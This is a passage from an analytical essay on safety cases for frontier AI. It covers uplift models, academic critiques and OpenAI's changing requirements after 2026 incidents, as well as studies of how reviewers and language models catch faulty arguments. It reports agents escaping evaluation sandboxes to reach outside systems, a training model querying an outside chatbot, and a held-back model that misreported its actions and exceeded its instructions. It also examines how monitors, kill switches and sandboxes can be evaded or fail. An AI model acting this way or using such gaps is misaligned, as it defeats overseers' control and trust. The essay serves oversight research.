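Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its six assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them cautious. Two of the assumptions are that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a helpful assistant might lead more people to try.

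Many of the claims rest on "expert assessment", and small changes in those judgements can reverse the conclusion. In the invented example, if a successful attempt caused five times as much damage, the uplift with the stronger safeguards would rise from $3 million to $15 million, which exceeds T. But the weaker safeguards would still allow six times as much uplift as the stronger ones, because *a* and *D* multiply both results equally. Like the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, the calculation is better for comparing designs than for predicting harm.

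The claim that the developer will act within a month is even weaker. It rests on the developer's own written procedures, which show what the company intends but not whether it would restrict a profitable model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater in their template because developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. Records of practice drills or earlier corrections would be better evidence, and Clymer and colleagues recommend drills.

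### The criticism from York

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, published a criticism of such safety cases in March 2026. They object that the cases' writers have borrowed the name and notation of safety engineering but much less of its practice. They think these cases declare a system safe because its developer found no problems when testing it for release. When aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe, they cite decisions they made throughout its design as well as the tests they ran before it entered service.

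This affects which safeguards a developer can still choose. After training, the developer can add filters and restrict access, but can no longer keep dangerous material out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might reason about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from an earlier stage. The capability comes partly from the training data, which is so vast that nobody can remove the capability completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, recognises that this is imperfect, adds further protection, and records the remaining risk and who has accepted it.

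The criticism is strongest against the inability template, whose main branch depends almost entirely on the model failing tests. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend drafting the safety case during development, using the draft to identify safeguards such as data filtering, and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief. The misuse case falls between the two. It is based on particular safeguards and includes continued testing after release, but its evidence that the safeguards are strong is still that a red team needed a long time to defeat them.

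The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can often explain why an engine part will hold from its materials and design, but nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour from its training in comparable detail. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI.

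They also find a structural fault in the inability template. It supports the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks and has plans to respond, but it gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The evidence shows that somebody might notice an attack, but not that the risk is acceptable. The missing argument would have to compare how quickly harm could occur with how quickly the developer could act, as the misuse case does when it compares three months with one.

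Feakins and colleagues give their own example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is as general as the claims they criticise. Below it, they take two hazardous events and ask what the developer did about each during development, at deployment and afterwards, so a reader could notice if a developer had done nothing during training. But the evidence in the example comes from published research on different methods, not from one finished system, so it doesn't show whether any actual model's safeguards would be enough.

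### Greenblatt's doubts

In a 2025 essay, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, proposed that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He worries that having to argue that a model is safe may distort how researchers think. This is close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the objection describes safety cases done badly. Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case weakens this reply because it shows how easily people can follow the form of the method while assuming the answer. Other supporters suggest more specific protections. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues want outside experts to write an opposing "risk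 case", and Goemans and colleagues include defeaters in the safety case diagram itself.

The uplift model also offers a partial answer, because its result can go against the developer. A team that enters the red team's times into it can't simply decide that the risk is below T. But the team can choose favourable values for the number of attempts or the damage, so an outside reviewer needs to see those values and how much the result depends on them. A risk report would need to include the same information. Its main advantage may be that it can succeed whether its estimate is 5% or 20%, whereas a safety case fails if it concludes that the risk is too high.

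Greenblatt also doubts that companies will manage to write high-confidence safety cases for AI systems better than top human experts, if such systems arrive within a few years. Developers would have to rule out that a system was secretly working against them, and he thinks known methods are unlikely to provide enough evidence. He expects less demanding safety cases to have some influence on companies, but not much, especially on the less responsible ones.

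Supporters of safety cases largely agree with him about the technical difficulty. Clymer and Gabrieli's team found no single argument that was practical, strong and applicable to very powerful systems. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They still want developers to write safety cases, partly because an explicit argument makes it easier for others to see what is missing. Whether that justifies the effort depends on what a company does when it can't complete the argument, which in the misuse example is not to release the model.

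## OpenAI's safeguard requirements before and after July 2026

A promise not to release a model without a complete safety argument constrains a developer only if the developer has said what a complete argument must include. OpenAI made such a promise in April 2025, in very general terms. Its requirements became much more specific after July 2026, when AI agents it was testing reached another company's systems.

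### "Sufficiently minimize"

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

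The thresholds are fairly specific. A model is High in the biological and chemical category if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Testers could compare novices with and without the model and find that it gives no such help.

The requirement for safeguards is much vaguer. "The safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk" could be said of a model at any dangerous level of capability, or of a chemical plant. OpenAI uses the phrase for both High and Critical models, though Critical models are far more dangerous. The only difference is the stage at which the safeguards must be ready. The definition of severe harm specifies how large the harm is but not how unlikely it has to be. A reviewer therefore can't name a set of safeguards that the requirement rules out.

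OpenAI does give more detail below that sentence. A model with High cyber capability needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. An appendix gives illustrative safeguards and ways to assess them. For a Critical model, the main instruction is to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Compliance is easy to check, because any further training would violate the instruction. But the instruction doesn't specify any safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when its specification is good enough to end the halt.

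According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes a Capabilities Report to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report to explain how it will design strong safeguards and verify that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

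A Safeguards Report can supply much of the detail that the general sentence lacks. If it describes a filter on requests for help with weapons and gives the share of those requests that got past it, a reviewer can ask what would happen without the filter. But the Safety Advisory Group still has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify a limit.

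OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Weaker safeguards could then count as sufficient even though OpenAI's model would be as dangerous as before.

When OpenAI wrote these requirements, it had not yet had to apply them to a hard case. It reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This was an inability argument, so OpenAI did not yet have to define "sufficiently".

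### What the July incident disproved

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) got past the restrictions that isolated them from the internet in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. They then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

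OpenAI had relied on the assumption that an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, can't affect anything outside it. In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, this is a domain assumption, but it differs from one about rain on a runway because a capable agent may search for weaknesses in its sandbox. A sandbox's success in containing weaker models is therefore weak evidence that it will contain a stronger one. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its existing safety assumptions were not strong enough.

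OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But the corresponding requirement, for safeguards against misalignment, applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether an evaluation counts as a deployment at all. As with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, whether the stricter requirement applied depended on how someone had classified the activity.

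Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated it on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and the training of its most capable models, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The July agents were in an evaluation, which was neither an internal deployment nor a training run.

### The first new requirements

OpenAI described its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. A second reason for the changes was preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on its latest models intended for deployment.

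One requirement concerns network controls, which OpenAI designed so that a single compromise of a research job, or of a service supporting it, is not enough to give unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. This resembles the ban on single failures in aircraft certification, and in both cases nobody has to list the weaknesses first. A reviewer can pick any component, assume that an agent has taken it over, and trace what the agent could then reach. The claim would be false if the design lacked the second barrier.

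Under the monitoring requirement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a short piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been violated, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

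An incident on 20 September tested these requirements. A research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to, and people were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. If both 30-minute limits had applied and been met, the run would have paused within an hour of the monitor detecting the behaviour.

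The monitor had worked, and the weak part of the requirement was the end, where teams "are expected to" pause. The network requirement also did not rule out the incident. The September gap was a mistake in the settings, which is arguably not a "compromise", so OpenAI could have met the requirement as written and still had the gap. The wording "No single fault, whether an intrusion or a wrong setting, lets a research job reach the internet" would have covered both.

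### The September guidelines, item by item

OpenAI responded by halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the halt, on 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that a developer should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Its guidelines for that documentation cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

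The Indian Express describes most of the technical items. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, adds several operational ones in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the guidelines heading by heading in his newsletter, thezvi. The table sorts the items by whether a reviewer could find that a particular training run violates them.

| Guideline | Checkable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks | Restates an aim | It doesn't say how to recognise every exploit |
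| Review training data with AI agents and by hand, and tune graders to penalise exploits | Partly | Records can show that a review took place, but not that it was thorough |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set blocking thresholds | Partly | Each threshold needs a number |
| Hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | Yes | A reviewer can inspect what the graders receive |
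| Invest heavily in sandboxes and research infrastructure | Restates an aim | Spending doesn't show that the sandbox holds |
| Attack the sandboxes, and every service a model could touch, using models from frontier runs | Yes | A reviewer can compare the services with the tests |
| Run live monitoring with high recall | Partly | "High" needs a number |
| Keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage | Yes | A tester can try to alter one |
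| Pause a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Yes | A tester can leave an alert unanswered |
| Give several senior leaders a veto each | Yes | A reviewer can look for each approval |
| Make leaders answerable for the safety case, including in performance reviews | Partly | This affects their incentives, but doesn't show that a run is safe |
| Make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model | Yes | A tester can pick a model and try to trace its output |
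| Invite dissent and imagine failures in advance | Partly | A meeting can take place without changing anything |
| Give a complete account of the remaining risks | Restates an aim | Nobody can show that the account is complete |
| Find the root cause of incidents and disclose the results | Partly | A reviewer can check for a report, but less easily for the true cause |

Hiding the reasoning from graders is the clearest of the safeguards. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If an automated grader also reads it and gives lower rewards for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious parts while acting the same way, and the monitors would see less. A reviewer can check whether a particular grader has access without settling how often this happens.

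The guideline on attacking the sandboxes is better than an ordinary security test because it specifies that the attackers should be checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model in training. A weak model's failure to escape is poor evidence that the sandbox has no gap, and checkpoints are close in ability to the model that the sandbox has to hold. But the model keeps improving, so a test from early in the run becomes weaker evidence as the run continues.

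A requirement for "high recall" becomes useful when it includes both a number and a limit on false alarms. Recall is the share of misaligned actions that a monitor flags, so a monitor with 99% recall would miss 100 out of 10,000. Without a limit on false alarms, a monitor could meet any recall target by flagging everything. If agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers have a thousand false alerts to deal with each day and may start to acknowledge them without looking.

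The rule about unacknowledged alerts is specific and easy to test, but it would not have stopped the run, because a human reviewer acknowledged the alert on 20 September. The August wording was better because it called for a pause unless the teams had established that the alert was false. Combining the two would give "the run pauses automatically unless somebody has recorded, within 30 minutes, why the alert is false".

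Each item marked "yes" in the table concerns a specific piece of equipment, record or decision. In April 2025, it was unclear from the general requirement whether a training run with editable transcripts was acceptable. By the end of September, it was clear that such a run was unacceptable. However, OpenAI was still only recommending most of these measures and expected them to change.

### What a list leaves out

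Mowshowitz still worries about "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists risks and a measure against each, and so is protected only against the listed risks. He thinks the industry would be far ahead of where it was if OpenAI fully carried out the guidelines, but he doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The insulin pump's hazard log had the same weakness when it omitted allergic reactions. The problem is worse for a capable agent. If engineers overlook one of a hundred ways an aircraft can fail, the aircraft is in danger only if that failure occurs, and most such failures are rare. But an agent that tries every way out of a sandbox will eventually reach the one the engineers missed, so covering 99% of the routes could give almost no protection. This assumes that the agent is persistent, can recognise the route and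 is free to try it without being stopped. Monitoring matters partly because it can allow someone to stop the agent.

A developer can also write requirements that don't depend on a list. For example, OpenAI's August rule on single compromises applies to any component that an agent might take over, for any reason. It relies on the barriers being independent, so a reviewer can look for anything they share, such as an administrator's account. Attacks by strong models can also reveal routes that no engineer had thought of, but neither such requirements nor these attacks show that no route remains.

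Mowshowitz also objects to what counts as a misalignment incident. He wants to include every case in which a model intends or attempts something unauthorized, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If only successful escapes count, a model that tries to leave its sandbox 50 times and fails each time has the same record as one that never tried. The developer learns that the model didn't escape, but not that only the sandbox stopped it. Intent is harder to establish than an escape, particularly if a model hides it, but failed attempts leave traces that a monitor can count.

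He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management. IT之家 lists the signatories as a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These three people share an employer, a deadline and a source of information, so their signatures are less independent than they appear.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. This caution is reasonable, but it applies to some claims more than others. Unexpected behaviour makes it hard to show that a model will not attempt an escape, but no harder to show that transcripts sit in write-once storage or that graders can't read a model's reasoning.

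### The November requirements

Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 18 November, OpenAI explained its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It concludes from what happened in July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

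Several of the measures pass the exclusion and removal tests:

- Frontier models have no live internet access during training. In August, Business Today had still reported "limited" access.
- Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.
- Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or communicate with agents from which they should be isolated.
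- Monitors cover every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools.

September's advice to invest heavily in sandboxes has become three specific barriers: the sandbox, the virtual machine and the perimeter. For each barrier, a reviewer can ask whether the other two would be enough without it. For example, if the virtual machine and the perimeter would still keep the model off the internet without the sandbox, the safety argument has some margin; if not, OpenAI is relying on sandboxing alone.

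Other statements have the same problem as the earlier requirements. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, which is close to the April 2025 wording. It requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could skip the review without breaking the rule.

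The vague statements matter most once a model leaves the research stage. According to IT之家, employees can then give it wider access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI can no longer cite the lack of an internet connection as a safeguard, and relies more on alignment, monitoring and system-level controls. These are harder to check than the safeguards used in the research stage, when the model has the least access.

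Some evidence suggests that the alignment requirement affects which models OpenAI releases. The company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model was not always honest about what it had done and went beyond its instructions without asking. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a safety threshold or was just a poor product.

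### What the 35 seconds measure

The most precise figure in the new arrangements comes from Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
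3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor or a person has told Control Room to stop the job, the engine refuses.

After Control Room receives the instruction to stop a job, the model can keep producing output for it for up to 35 seconds. The delay comes from caching, in which the system stores recent permissions so it can handle a very large number of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

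This requirement is well made. A tester can check it by starting a job, sending the instruction and timing the last piece of output. It doesn't depend on the research job obeying, which was part of the problem in September. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. The Insider reports that this rule applied first to frontier research, with other research to follow within days, and that OpenAI continuously checks whether anyone is running models outside the system.

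Stopping a dangerous model would take longer than Control Room's 35 seconds, which leave out the time to notice a problem and decide what to do, as CIOL points out. If a monitor sends the instruction itself, these steps may be quick. If people have to decide, the August limits allow 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. In September, most of the delay came from a run that failed to stop and from confusion about whether it should. Control Room addresses the failure to stop, but the confusion calls for a rule about who decides and what happens if they hesitate.

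Stopping the model's output also doesn't stop everything else. CIOL notes that the underlying research process may continue after it loses access to the model. A program the model already wrote and started might keep running too, unless something else shuts it down. To infer "no further harm" from "no further output after 35 seconds", the safety case needs at least three assumptions, each of which a reviewer can challenge separately: that someone gives the instruction in time, that nothing already running can do damage, and that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many alerts were false.

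OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Six weeks earlier, it had called safety cases an aspiration. These statements can both be true if the approved documents are early versions of what the company hopes to write. Approval means that somebody agreed to the job, but a reader can't learn anything about the job's safeguards from it without knowing the standard for approval.

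### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would apply to the whole industry rather than to single training runs. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) summarises their proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that follows human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

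They want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This gives "sufficient safeguards" some meaning, since it rules out a powerful model that nobody can monitor. But "reliably" is imprecise in the same way as "high recall". A usable standard might specify what share of planted violations a monitor must catch, how many false alarms it may raise and how hard the model should be trying to evade it.

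To measure capability, they suggest combining other evaluations with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token of a text with *N* tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better.

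Perplexity is precise, but it is awkward to use as a common limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e⁻²⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are e² (about 7.4) and e^2.5 (about 12.2), though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring prediction per character would remove this difference, but the laboratories would still have to agree on which text to use.

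Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could stay within a perplexity limit while becoming much more capable. This is presumably why Altman and Brockman want other evaluations alongside it, but nobody has agreed on those yet either. Business Standard notes that there is no accepted measure of how far an AI system may exceed human ability before restrictions should apply. A perplexity of 5 doesn't correspond to any known distance from human ability, so someone would have to establish that connection before a number could express the proposed limit on capability.

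Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity to help create a common measure, but InfoCom notes that the values come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. For now, only the company training a model could tell whether it had crossed a limit defined in this way.

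## Studies of whether reviewers notice circular and unsupported claims

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, so it depends on people or software to notice when a case is weak. Few published studies examine how well they do this. Those studies are small, and none shows how often a reviewer catches a circular claim.

### Two readers, three safety cases

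In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) investigated how common faulty reasoning was in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that non-experts could follow. These were a case for letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a preliminary case for treating all of Europe's airspace as one system, and a case for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation.

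Two of the four researchers separately read each case and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then discussed what they had marked and agreed on which items were fallacies. For the two airspace cases, they read only the main diagrams, which filled eleven pages in total. The overlap in the table is calculated from their tallies.

| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
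|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reader found a little under two thirds of the 45 fallacies on the combined list, but they had only 8 in common, or 18%. Some of this gap comes from how they counted one poor inference that appeared 15 times in the first case. Reader B marked it every time, while Reader A marked it a few times and then ignored it. But counting it as a single mistake still gives an overlap of only 5 out of 31, or 16%, so the repetition doesn't explain why the readers found such different things.

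The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes both readers missed. Counting the repeated inference once, Reader A found 5 of Reader B's 12 mistakes, or about 42%. If the 24 mistakes A found were the same share of all the mistakes in the three cases, there were about 58 in total, and the two readers together missed nearly half. The true number would be higher if some mistakes are much easier to see than others, and lower if the readers tended to look for different things. Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to collect more fallacies, not to measure agreement, so these figures are only a by-product of their study, but they still support having more than one reviewer.

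The most common problem in the first case was evidence that did not bear on the claim. In one step, four statements are meant to support the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one is about validity. The other three are that somebody has specified various parts of the training, which would also be true of a bad course.

The readers had particular trouble agreeing on which language was vague. In the first case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different ones. In the whole-airspace case, they agreed on two of six. The top-level goal of that case was "the airspace is safe", which fails the exclusion test, but the tallies don't show whether either reader objected to it.

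### A list of 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues then wrote a list of fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. They started from five general catalogues and removed the fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case, which left 33 in eight groups. One group is circular reasoning, in which an argument uses its own claim as a premise or "defines a key term in a way that makes its ...". Defining "safe" as "does not cause harm" has this effect.

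Neither reader recorded any circular reasoning in the three safety cases. Either the cases contained none or both readers missed it. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody knew in advance what mistakes the cases contained.

The list leaves out wishful thinking, on the grounds that a safety case is very unlikely to rely on it openly. This is reasonable for a list that people apply to a text. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did a lot of damage without anyone having to write it down as a premise, so a reviewer who checked only the wording of the aircraft's safety case could have missed it.

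NASA partly funded this study and later paid for work on the broader question of whether safety cases do what people claim for them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. They returned to the subject in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). A safety case could "work" in one sense and fail in another. For example, writing it might lead engineers to add a valve they had forgotten, even if the regulator who later reads it misses every fallacy.

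### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports a much more thorough review of a single case. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is an inability argument, which holds that Gemini is not capable of causing severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests on proxy tasks show Gemini lacks at least one of these.

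The reviewers first read the case without a set method. They then applied Assurance 2.0, listed defeaters for each step and developed three counter-cases. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but found an undefined term at the top of the argument and an unsupported claim further down.

The undefined term was "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that nobody can review a safety case until its developer has defined the property it claims. They had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reader who doesn't know whether the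 guardrails are part of the system can't apply the removal test, which involves asking what would happen without them.

The unsupported claim was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses it to argue that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The safety case labels the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that contained neither. It said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

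They answered with two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that had passed the ordinary controls caused the damage without any stealth.

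The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate harm. It would still have to provide evidence for that narrower claim, since a model might be able to disguise a deliberate change as an honest mistake.

Two of the reviewers also applied the test for discriminating evidence to the results on stealth and situational awareness. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". Other researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole safety case, and Rushby (2017) mentions that NASA's Mallory Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve of these.

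The reviewers credit their structured method with finding these problems. This review isn't enough to confirm that, because no second team reviewed the same case without the method, and nobody knows how many problems the six reviewers missed. A careful review can also take four person-months, and a company that requires a safety case for every research job can't put that much work into each one.

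### Language models as reviewers

The cost of expert reviewers is one reason people want to automate the work. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues looked for ways to do this before today's language models existed, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), the tools of that period mostly checked structure, such as whether every claim leads down to some evidence, and offered little help in judging the evidence. Such a tool would flag the claim about flight crew training if the box under it were empty, but not if it held three irrelevant statements.

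Researchers then began using language models, mainly to generate defeaters. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed the idea, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined one model. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) reported that language models could find known and new defeaters for two systems.

NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) were unconvinced by proposals to use language models to write or assess assurance arguments. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, only eight of which described a study of how well the models did. Some of these studies asked the model questions about the notation that are answered in online manuals. Others tested whether it could reproduce something that people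 had written.

One study of the second kind came closest to measuring a hit rate. A model looked for defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors compared its answers with an existing list. It completely matched more than half of the defeaters. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, far simpler than the safety case for a real aircraft. A second reviewer is meant to find what the first missed, but a match with a human list can't show whether the model did this.

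Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown that the models work for this purpose, and they think using them could reduce safety. Somebody has to supervise the models' output, which is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing the models with cheaper help, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters. Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies could serve as such a checklist.

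### 960 reviews of four assurance cases

Later in 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *LLMs as Judges*, had language models review whole assurance cases, not only defeaters. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. One of the four assurance cases was for a pump that lets patients control their own painkiller doses.

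Each model reviewed every case against four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is sound, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it is convincing. Three styles of prompt and five repetitions brought the total to 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

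The best results came from DeepSeek-R1 when it had step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. Its reviews scored better for being informative, averaging about 1.2, than for being useful, averaging 2.7. Its review of the pump's safety case shows how feedback can seem more informative than it is. The safety case includes the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated", with nothing to support it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing support and suggested adding test results, hazard analysis reports or clinical data. Yu and colleagues give this as a sample of highly informative feedback, but the same advice would suit almost any claim about any medical device. It doesn't mention a valve, a dose limit or anything else that prevents over-infusion.

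Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap but also wrongly reported that the claim about under-infusion had no support, apparently because the two claims had the same label in the diagram. Other false alarms concerned documents that a safety case referred to but the models had not received.

All four models also missed some of the claims that had nothing beneath them, even though the safety case marked these claims as undeveloped. Spotting them is easier than recognising an empty claim, because the reviewer only has to notice a symbol. The criterion for sound structure also covers circular arguments, but Yu and colleagues don't mention these in their summary of what the models could and couldn't do.

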